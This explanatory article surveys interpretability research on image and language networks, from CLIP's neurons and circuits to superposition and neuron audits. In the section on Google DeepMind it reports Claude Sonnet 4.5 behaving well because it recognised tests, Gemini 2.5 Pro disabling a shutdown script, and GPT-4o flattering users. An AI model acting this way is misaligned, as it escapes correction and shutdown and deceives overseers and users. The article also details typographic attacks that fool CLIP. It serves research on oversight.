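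Besides reporting their favourite examples, the researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a margin of 12 percentage points either way. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Gabriel Goh told Fortune (2021) that such networks may be "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

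These neurons helped to explain a strange error. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. One neuron shows how this kind of mistake can arise. It responds to piggy banks and to other signs of money, including a row of dollar signs, and its activation counts as evidence for the label "piggy bank". Writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog therefore supplies the evidence without the piggy bank. The team tested such labels on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with text that changed about 7 or 8% of the pixels:

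| Text on the picture | Label it should produce | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

How much studying CLIP's neurons contributed to these attacks is debatable. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify pictures. The team found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying the names of ImageNet categories, which requires no knowledge of neurons. But "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are not category names, and the team found them by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. Examining the neurons explained the error and extended it to cases that a search through category names would have missed.

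The neurons also did not explain all of CLIP's abilities. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. Its researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the ability did not break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city".

### Circuits in vision transformers

Most of this early work was on convolutional networks, and researchers have since had to adapt the idea of a circuit to transformers. In a vision transformer, components called attention heads move information between image patches, and blocks of ordinary neurons process each patch separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so recent papers often define a circuit as a set of heads or of connections between components.

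CLIP's written-label error became a popular test case. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained simple classifiers on every layer of several CLIP models to find where information about written text appears. Attention layers add this information to the list that summarises the whole picture, while the neuron blocks remove or obscure it. Switching off the responsible attention heads for that list only makes the network less likely to be misled by a false label. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds such heads without labelled examples, and criticises *Dyslexify*'s search as increasingly noisy in deeper models.

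In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections between components. To find the circuit for zebras, they use photographs of zebras and copies in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background. They go through the connections one by one, replacing the signal each carries for the original photograph with the signal it carries for the edited copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly drops, they discard the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, provided that the network still classifies zebras about as accurately when only those connections carry information about them. These circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. The same procedure also isolated circuits that carry the influence of a written label, and damping them reduced the label's effect on CLIP.

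Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, come closer to the original aim of naming each step. They replaced the neuron blocks of CLIP and DINOv2 with trained approximations that have 49,152 features per layer, of which at most 1,024 are active at a time. They used these to trace how the networks recognise icons for abstract ideas. A network might recognise an icon for "angry", for instance, from its colours and shapes, then from a face or fire. CLIP processed icons with writing on them through a separate route, from shapes to features for text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions.

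Ding and colleagues also tested whether these routes matter. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced influence cut the probability of the right answer about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. But the circuits are incomplete, since the team had to add 3 to 4% of the strongly active features outside the circuit to nearly restore the original score. Icons are also much simpler than photographs.

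Circuit research has reached the type of network that people use now, and software does much of the tracing that once took months. The models studied are still small, with roughly 90 million weights compared with DINOv3's 6.7 billion, and the explanations are often coarser. An engineer can use a list of attention heads to find where CLIP processes written text and what to switch off, but nobody could rebuild CLIP's reading ability from that list the way Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve detectors.

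### The rest of the network

A few well-chosen circuits don't show that a whole network can be understood. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because curves are simple and easy to draw, and because the detectors are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection back. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Most of the network was less well understood, especially the later layers, where it distinguishes a husky from an Eskimo dog. Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to understand one completely.

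Better tools have filled some of the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of learned features, and found more curve detectors that weren't visible in individual neurons. The sample of 50 CLIP neurons is also a partial answer, because the neurons weren't chosen as the best examples. However, the researchers graded the neurons themselves, and they judged only what the neurons respond to, not how the rest of the network uses them. The share of neurons that people can read is also a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour they can explain, since most of the sampled neurons were readable but CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco still hadn't been located.

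Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who agreed that nobody understands how neural networks work, thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, he compares testing a network from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be wrong. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see many false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that an engineer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail, and that such knowledge is more likely to carry over to future systems.

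He thinks the field can measure its progress. One test replaces a network's activations with those a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the network still performs as well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit. Existing methods all score zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from language models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team used new models that it had trained to have few connections, and Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from those models are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes to extend the method to existing models. For now, the method offers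 little help with a network like DINOv3, which was not trained to have few connections.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because networks absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all in mind. Studying only the parts relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, since being certain of the answer would also require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Even a less certain answer is hard to defend, because some components take over when others fail. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and regards the research as a gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded. The commenter also wants the work to continue but objects to promising that it will produce complete understanding.

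## The views that knowing the training or testing the behaviour is enough

Some researchers think Gao's gamble is unnecessary. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that people should study how a network learns, because its trained weights may be too complicated to understand. Other critics want to judge networks by their behaviour, or by broad patterns in their activity, much as doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing why they work. A person could accept either view and reject the other.

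### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording say that people have so far understood only things they can describe compactly. The code that trains an image recogniser is compact, and people who know it can write variants that solve other problems. Whether the trained weights also have a compact description depends on the task.

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In the board game Go, 800 moves with 100 plausible options each give 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and nobody knows a compact way to say how good a position is. Singling out one game would take about 5,300 facts, each ruling out half of the games that remain. Good play also depends on a very long list of rules, and whichever few a player learns, the rest still matter a great deal.

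Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising images is more like Go, because the visual world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and none of this follows from a general principle. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, which could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. InceptionV1 has 68 times as many, so it has plenty of redundancy. But Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot meaningfully understand even the compressed networks.

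The number of parameters in a network is an imperfect measure of its complexity, though. A table of the first 100,000 square numbers is long, but one short rule generates all of it. Similarly, one pattern of weights, rotated, describes most of what ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 do. Still, the handmade copy of those neurons handled colour and texture less well than the originals, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect of a short description.

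They write that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that this would be far easier than understanding a brain. They do not claim to have proved that understanding is impossible, but they suggest that someone look for such a proof.

Their most important concession is that most of the information in a trained network comes from the training pictures. The architecture, loss and learning rule fit into short formulas and are the parts of the recipe people understand best, but they contain little of that information. Reading the contents and labels of a million pictures to someone would not give that person a meaningful understanding of them.

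### A physics of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about a theory of training. They think the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about the training process is hidden. But they admit that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, and that no unified theory explains why the methods work.

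Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, and some pieces of it already work. For example, the best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer). Theorists write the rate as η = η₀·nᶜ, where n is the width, and work out the exponent c for each part of the network. Engineers can then find η₀ by experimenting on a small network and reuse it for a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes.

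Lillicrap and Kording had warned against comparing brains to a gas. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime of experience. Simon and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they want to predict averages, such as a network's overall error, not what a particular neuron means. They advocate studying the training process, but they don't think it is enough. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and for those they look to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, which they call the biology to their physics.

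### What the recipe leaves open

The two-weight network could reach different solutions from different starting weights, but they all did the same multiplication. In other cases, one training recipe allows solutions that behave differently on new pictures. A toy version of the networks that identified fish partly by anglers' fingers computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a picture shows a fish and 0 if not, and x₂ is the same for fingers. It should output 1 for a fish. If every training picture of a fish also shows an angler's fingers, and no other training picture shows fingers, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them equally and the difference between them stays at its starting value.

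| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights | Output for a fish with an angler | Output for a fish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The code and the data are identical in all three runs, but only the second network is good at recognising a fish in the sea. Larger and more varied datasets rule out many such shortcuts, and Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a real training recipe leaves undetermined. In the toy case, reading the weights reveals the problem immediately, but testing only on anglers' photographs does not, because all three networks get perfect scores.

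### Weather forecasts and terabytes

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for the site AI Frontiers, argues that explaining a network neuron by neuron is the wrong way to study a complex system. Meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up neurons. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small factors went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that a network's decisions are similar, and call it an assumption that those decisions consist of steps a person could follow.

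They also argue that the models are too large for a short explanation to capture. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If such a short text captured what a model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A summary can keep a model's main features, but it loses the unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones.

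A kilobyte is a very strict limit. No biologist could fully describe an animal in a paragraph, and an engineer could consult a long manual one page at a time. The point about unusual cases is better, but it also counts against testing, because cases that are rare in the world will usually be rare in the test. Weather forecasters ignore single molecules, but they use well-understood equations for the movement of air and heat. Nobody has such equations for what an image network will do with a new picture.

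Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including feature visualisation, whose images are often too strange to interpret unless researchers pick the best ones. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, involved in a single task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

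But Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to look inside networks. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a language model more honest. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also complain that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that safety requires mechanistic interpretability.

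In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to several common objections. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Some sceptics say that engineers need results and not theories, and Potts compares this to structural engineers doing without models of wind. Others cite computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more computing power beat methods full of human knowledge. Potts answers that analysis can also make simple methods work at a larger scale. Transformers can now handle very long texts partly because researchers studied how earlier ones represented each word's position.

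Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved a model, and two of his examples are image networks. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what the layers of a leading ImageNet network responded to, and used it to design a better one. Later researchers found that large vision transformers were storing general information in patches of plain background, and improved them by adding a few spare "register" tokens to hold it. Neither improvement required anyone to trace a circuit, so the examples support the coarser approach of Hendrycks and Hiscott at least as well.

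### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London defends testing by comparing AI to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that confident explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong. London trusts careful trials more than plausible explanations where knowledge of causes is incomplete, and warns that insisting on simpler but less accurate models means missing diagnoses.

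London thinks regulators should limit each network to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, because a high score does not make it fit for every use. London also wants developers to test the network on data from varied settings, look for the conditions in which it fails and keep checking it after release. In one of London's cases, a network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The prediction is accurate for patients who receive that care, so it would be a terrible way to decide who needs it.

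In that case doctors knew enough about asthma to see the problem. An image network may rely on something that nobody would think to check, such as an angler's fingers, and tests will reveal this only if they happen to include the right pictures. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that a finite set of tests cannot show what a system will do in unforeseen circumstances.

Drug trials have an advantage over tests of image networks because they recruit people similar to those doctors will later treat. The match is imperfect, as London acknowledges, but human bodies change slowly. An image network may encounter images from a new type of camera or from a country that was missing from its tests. People may also try to fool it, for example by writing "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat, a problem that drugs don't face.

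Blackman reviewed the medical debate in 2025 and was persuaded by the case against black boxes that act on their own, but not by the case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who checks a network's suggestion can catch some of the errors that testing missed. Even approximate explanations may help with this, according to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report.

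### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also come to judge its methods by results. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a language model, comparing them with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples.

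The linear probe was nearly perfect, even when the requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways. A classifier that used only about 20 of the autoencoder's features could fit the training examples, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected such a classifier to cope better with new kinds of request, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The autoencoders helped the team spot accidental differences in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could do that kind of job about as well.

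Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, and late in 2025 it explained its new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It wants researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and to try the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model.

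The team's main example is Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that was related to being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Behavioural testing alone had been misleading, and the researchers corrected the result by changing the model's internals. But they needed only one pair of prompts to calculate the direction, and they had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

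In another case, the team did not need to look inside the network to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Developers of an image encoder such as DINOv3 can't use this method, because the network writes no reasoning and takes no instructions, but they can train linear probes on its activations.

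Gao is less impressed by such methods because he wants to know why a fix works. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares them to changing software settings more or less at random until a bug disappears. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time, but considers it one bet among several and wants to judge it by the same practical tests as everything else.

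Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was still cautious in October 2026, after Cammarata published an essay arguing that neurons are much easier to read than most researchers believe. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worries that researchers will struggle to prove they have found all of a neuron's roles, even when some are clear. A detector for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks.

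Potts concedes the most on safety, where he thinks progress has come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and engineers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it fail. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them.

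## Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 (number 55 in the layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues presented it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things an observer considers unrelated. If most neurons are like this, nobody can explain a network by describing its neurons one at a time. Much of the field therefore went looking for a different unit. Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper, now thinks this was a mistake. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the neuron.

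### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for neurons like 4e:55 is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions. A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, for example, because two numbers describe its whole state. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in a very small network. It receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

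h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of n constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as InceptionV1's neurons do. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed list. Gradient descent adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x′ and x.

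Whether the recovery works depends on WᵀW, which contains the dot product of each pair of columns. If all the columns have length 1, each dot product is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of 0 and do not interfere. But two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network with five features must either drop three or accept some interference.

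Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Neighbouring features have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and features two corners apart have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative ones. A constant of b = −0.31 removes the neighbours' false signals but also reduces the correct answer to 0.69. Making every column about 20% longer and lowering b to about −0.45 fixes this, and the network returns 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

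The trouble starts when two features are present at once:

| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, the network outputs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are present together, it outputs neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same kind of mistake in a network that classifies a dog and a heart together as an apple.

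Such mistakes matter little if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present with probability p, independently of the others and always with a value of 1, then a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three has an expected squared error of 3p(1 − p). When p is 50%, that error is 0.75, compared with about 1.51 for the pentagon. When p is 5%, it is 0.14, compared with only 0.03 for the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar switch in training. The toy network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but arranged all five in a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

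Most of the things an image network must recognise are sparse in this sense, since few photographs contain a car and fewer contain a whale. A large layer also has many more dimensions than the toy network. The layer mixed4e has 832 neurons, and two random directions in 832 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√832 ≈ 0.035, a ninth of the interference between neighbours in the pentagon. Superposition would therefore be a sensible way for a network to store many features, but this doesn't prove that InceptionV1 does so. The toy network also has to reproduce every feature it receives, whereas an image classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it choose a label.

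### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons hard to avoid. In the pentagon, a neuron that carries the first of the two compressed numbers has an activation of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Three unrelated features therefore activate it positively.

However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. Suppose two neurons encode two features as a₁ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ and a₂ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂. Both neurons respond to both features because the features' directions are at an angle to the neurons. But those directions are perpendicular to each other, so there is no superposition. A later layer can recover x₁ without interference from x₂ by adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71.

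Superposition is a claim about the network, and researchers can test it by counting features and dimensions. Polysemanticity also depends on the observer, because "unrelated" means that someone has failed to see a relation. Cammarata's essay lists five possible reasons for this failure. The researcher's tools may be poor, or the explanations drawn from them may be. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or its data. The neuron may have come to represent a few related things, or it may really represent unrelated things that rarely occur together. Only the last is superposition, but for several years researchers tended to assume it whenever they found a neuron they couldn't interpret.

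### Unmixing a layer with a sparse autoencoder

If features share directions, a researcher could try to recover those directions and ignore the neurons. The standard tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − c) + d)

â = Vf + c

Here a is the list of activations in one layer and f is a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, Wₑ is another table of weights, and c and d are constants. Training minimises the loss

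L = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

while keeping the columns of V at a fixed length. The first term is small when â closely matches the original activations. The second charges a price λ for every unit of feature strength, so the autoencoder uses as few features as it can.

Suppose the activations in the pentagon are 0.31 and 0.95, which is the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder can represent them as one unit of feature 2, with a penalty of λ, or as 1.62 units each of features 1 and 3, with a penalty of 3.24λ. It uses feature 2 because the penalty is lower. But if features 1 and 3 were both present at one unit each, the activations would equal 0.62 units of feature 2, and the autoencoder would wrongly represent them as feature 2 for the same reason. It therefore recovers the network's features only if those features are sparse.

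In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. Gorton found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations of the known ones, and also split some polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings. This supports the idea that a direction across several neurons is sometimes the best unit of description in these layers.

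But the missing curve detectors may be less separate than they look. The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so another detector can always fit between two existing ones. Researchers at Goodfire AI, where Cammarata works, found in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026) that when a network represents something along a curved surface, each autoencoder feature captures only part of it. Gorton's new detectors could then be more points on a ring that the ten known neurons already sample. They would still be correct descriptions of InceptionV1, but the number of features would depend partly on the size of the researcher's dictionary.

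*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a deeper doubt about whether a large enough catalogue of single-meaning features would completely describe a network. Sparse autoencoders also find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Cammarata objects that people who use them end up studying the autoencoder and usually ignore the original network.

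Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. If that holds for image networks too, researchers gain little sparsity by using autoencoder features instead of neurons, and the remaining question is whether people can interpret the neurons.

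### A V shape in the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of pictures that activate 4e:55. When he returned to it for the essay, he spent a few seconds asking what the pictures might all have in common and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to Hindustan Times, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it.

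The neuron's response to the pool table is better evidence for the V description than its response to the fox. A neuron that simply combined a cat detector with a car detector might respond to a fox, which looks like a cat, but we wouldn't expect it to respond to the corner of a table. The description can also be refuted, because it excludes some things. But Cammarata found the V by looking at the pictures it is supposed to explain, and the V fits cat legs, which the 2020 description also listed, less obviously. Drawn V shapes of different angles and sizes would be as good a test of this neuron as drawn curves were of the curve detectors.

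On 30 October Cammarata revised the passage. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This claim is weaker than "it's a V-shape neuron" and probably more accurate. If the neuron responds more to a cat's face than to a plain V of the same size and sharpness, it carries some information about cats that the word "V" leaves out. The neuron could have a single theme and still leave it unclear whether the image contains a cat.

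Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which InceptionV1's car detector feeds into neurons that respond mainly to dogs. In 2020 he and Olah took this as superposition and assumed that later neurons would put the car feature back together. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, such as facing a particular way, in cars, dogs and other objects. A connection from a car detector to a pose neuron makes sense because cars, like dogs, can face left. The circuit was the only example of its kind that the team published or that Cammarata ever saw, so if his new reading is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in an image network disappears. That would not be evidence against superposition, and InceptionV1 has thousands of other neurons.

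The last layer of InceptionV1 was harder to explain away, because almost none of its neurons had a clear meaning. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers learn badly. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with design improvements that other engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. He judges 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in these versions easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that an ImageNet classifier has enough neurons to do its job while keeping them readable. The original network's last layer is still hard to read, and the evidence would be stronger if other judges agreed with his ratings.

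### How a neuron's meanings could branch

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with recursive generalisation, the hypothesis that a neuron's meanings branch out from one another during training and so stay related. In his main example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, even though each step followed from the one before.

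Another language-model neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

The idea goes back to a subsection of Goh and colleagues' 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons. They described most of the neurons as "multi-faceted", meaning they respond to several distinct cases of one abstract theme. The neuron for Spider-Man, spiders and the written word "spider" fits recursive generalisation well. Of the sampled neurons, 18% seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recursive generalisation predicts that a closer look, perhaps at earlier stages of training, would reveal how those things are related.

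Gradient descent makes the hypothesis plausible, at least for networks that use ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum for a picture of a car is −0.4. Its activation is zero and would stay zero if a weight changed slightly, so the gradient from this picture doesn't change the neuron's incoming weights. If the sum is 0.1, the gradient can be nonzero and training can strengthen the response. A neuron therefore acquires new uses among the pictures it already responds to a little. Still, early in training a neuron's weights are more or less random, and so are the pictures that activate it, so a new use that is close to the neuron's current meaning may seem unrelated to a person. The toy network also reached its pentagon by gradient descent, so we can't decide between the two hypotheses from the learning rule alone.

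Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and tracked over time the least readable neurons he could find. They spread to what he considered reasonable neighbouring concepts. These are the essay's most relevant observations because they concern the hardest cases in an image network, but Cammarata both chose the neurons and judged which concepts counted as neighbouring.

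Cammarata also thinks that each neuron understood makes the others easier to understand, much as each solved crossword entry supplies letters for the rest, because its meaning limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing. If a neuron receives strong positive weights from detectors for wheels and windows, it probably isn't a detector for fruit. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. A researcher looking for a "deception" unit, for instance, may find that the network has none and that deceptive behaviour comes from smaller pieces that nobody would have thought to look for. He calls the most hopeful version of this argument, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

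Wrong descriptions of neurons are harder to catch than wrong crossword entries, which usually produce an impossible word nearby and can be checked against a printed solution. Someone who wrongly believes that a neuron detects fruit can often describe the next neuron in a way that fits that belief, so errors could compound as well. Whether understanding accumulates as Cammarata hopes depends on how strictly researchers test each description against the network. The handmade curve detectors remain the best example of such a test in an image network.

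### What the audits counted

The essay drew attention mostly for its numbers on language models. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, he now puts the share of neurons with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, the essay reports about 90%, counted in neuron poles, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range of activation. About 7% of the poles have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

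| Audit | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half of the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons sampled at random | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the 2023 figure corresponds to 5,203 neurons. A neuron counted only if an explanation could predict much of the variation in its activation. The 2026 audit of the same model counted neurons with one main meaning, which is an easier criterion to satisfy. For example, a Titanic neuron from Cammarata's recent work responds most strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one main meaning, but the explanation "the Titanic" could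 still predict its exact activations poorly. The tools also improved between the two audits, and nobody has published how many neurons would meet the 2023 criterion with today's tools. The increase from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different standard.

Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. For a result of 70% in a sample of 500 neurons, it is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the increase. That margin doesn't include mistakes or leniency in judging the neurons.

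The Qwen3-32B figure also comes from a different model than the 2023 one, and it counts poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) rather than neurons. If 100 neurons each had one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative, all 200 poles would have a single job, but none of the neurons would. Counting poles makes sense for many recent language models because they compute an activation by multiplying two sums, which lets it be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. InceptionV1's neurons are never negative, so the distinction doesn't arise for them. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, praises the work but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

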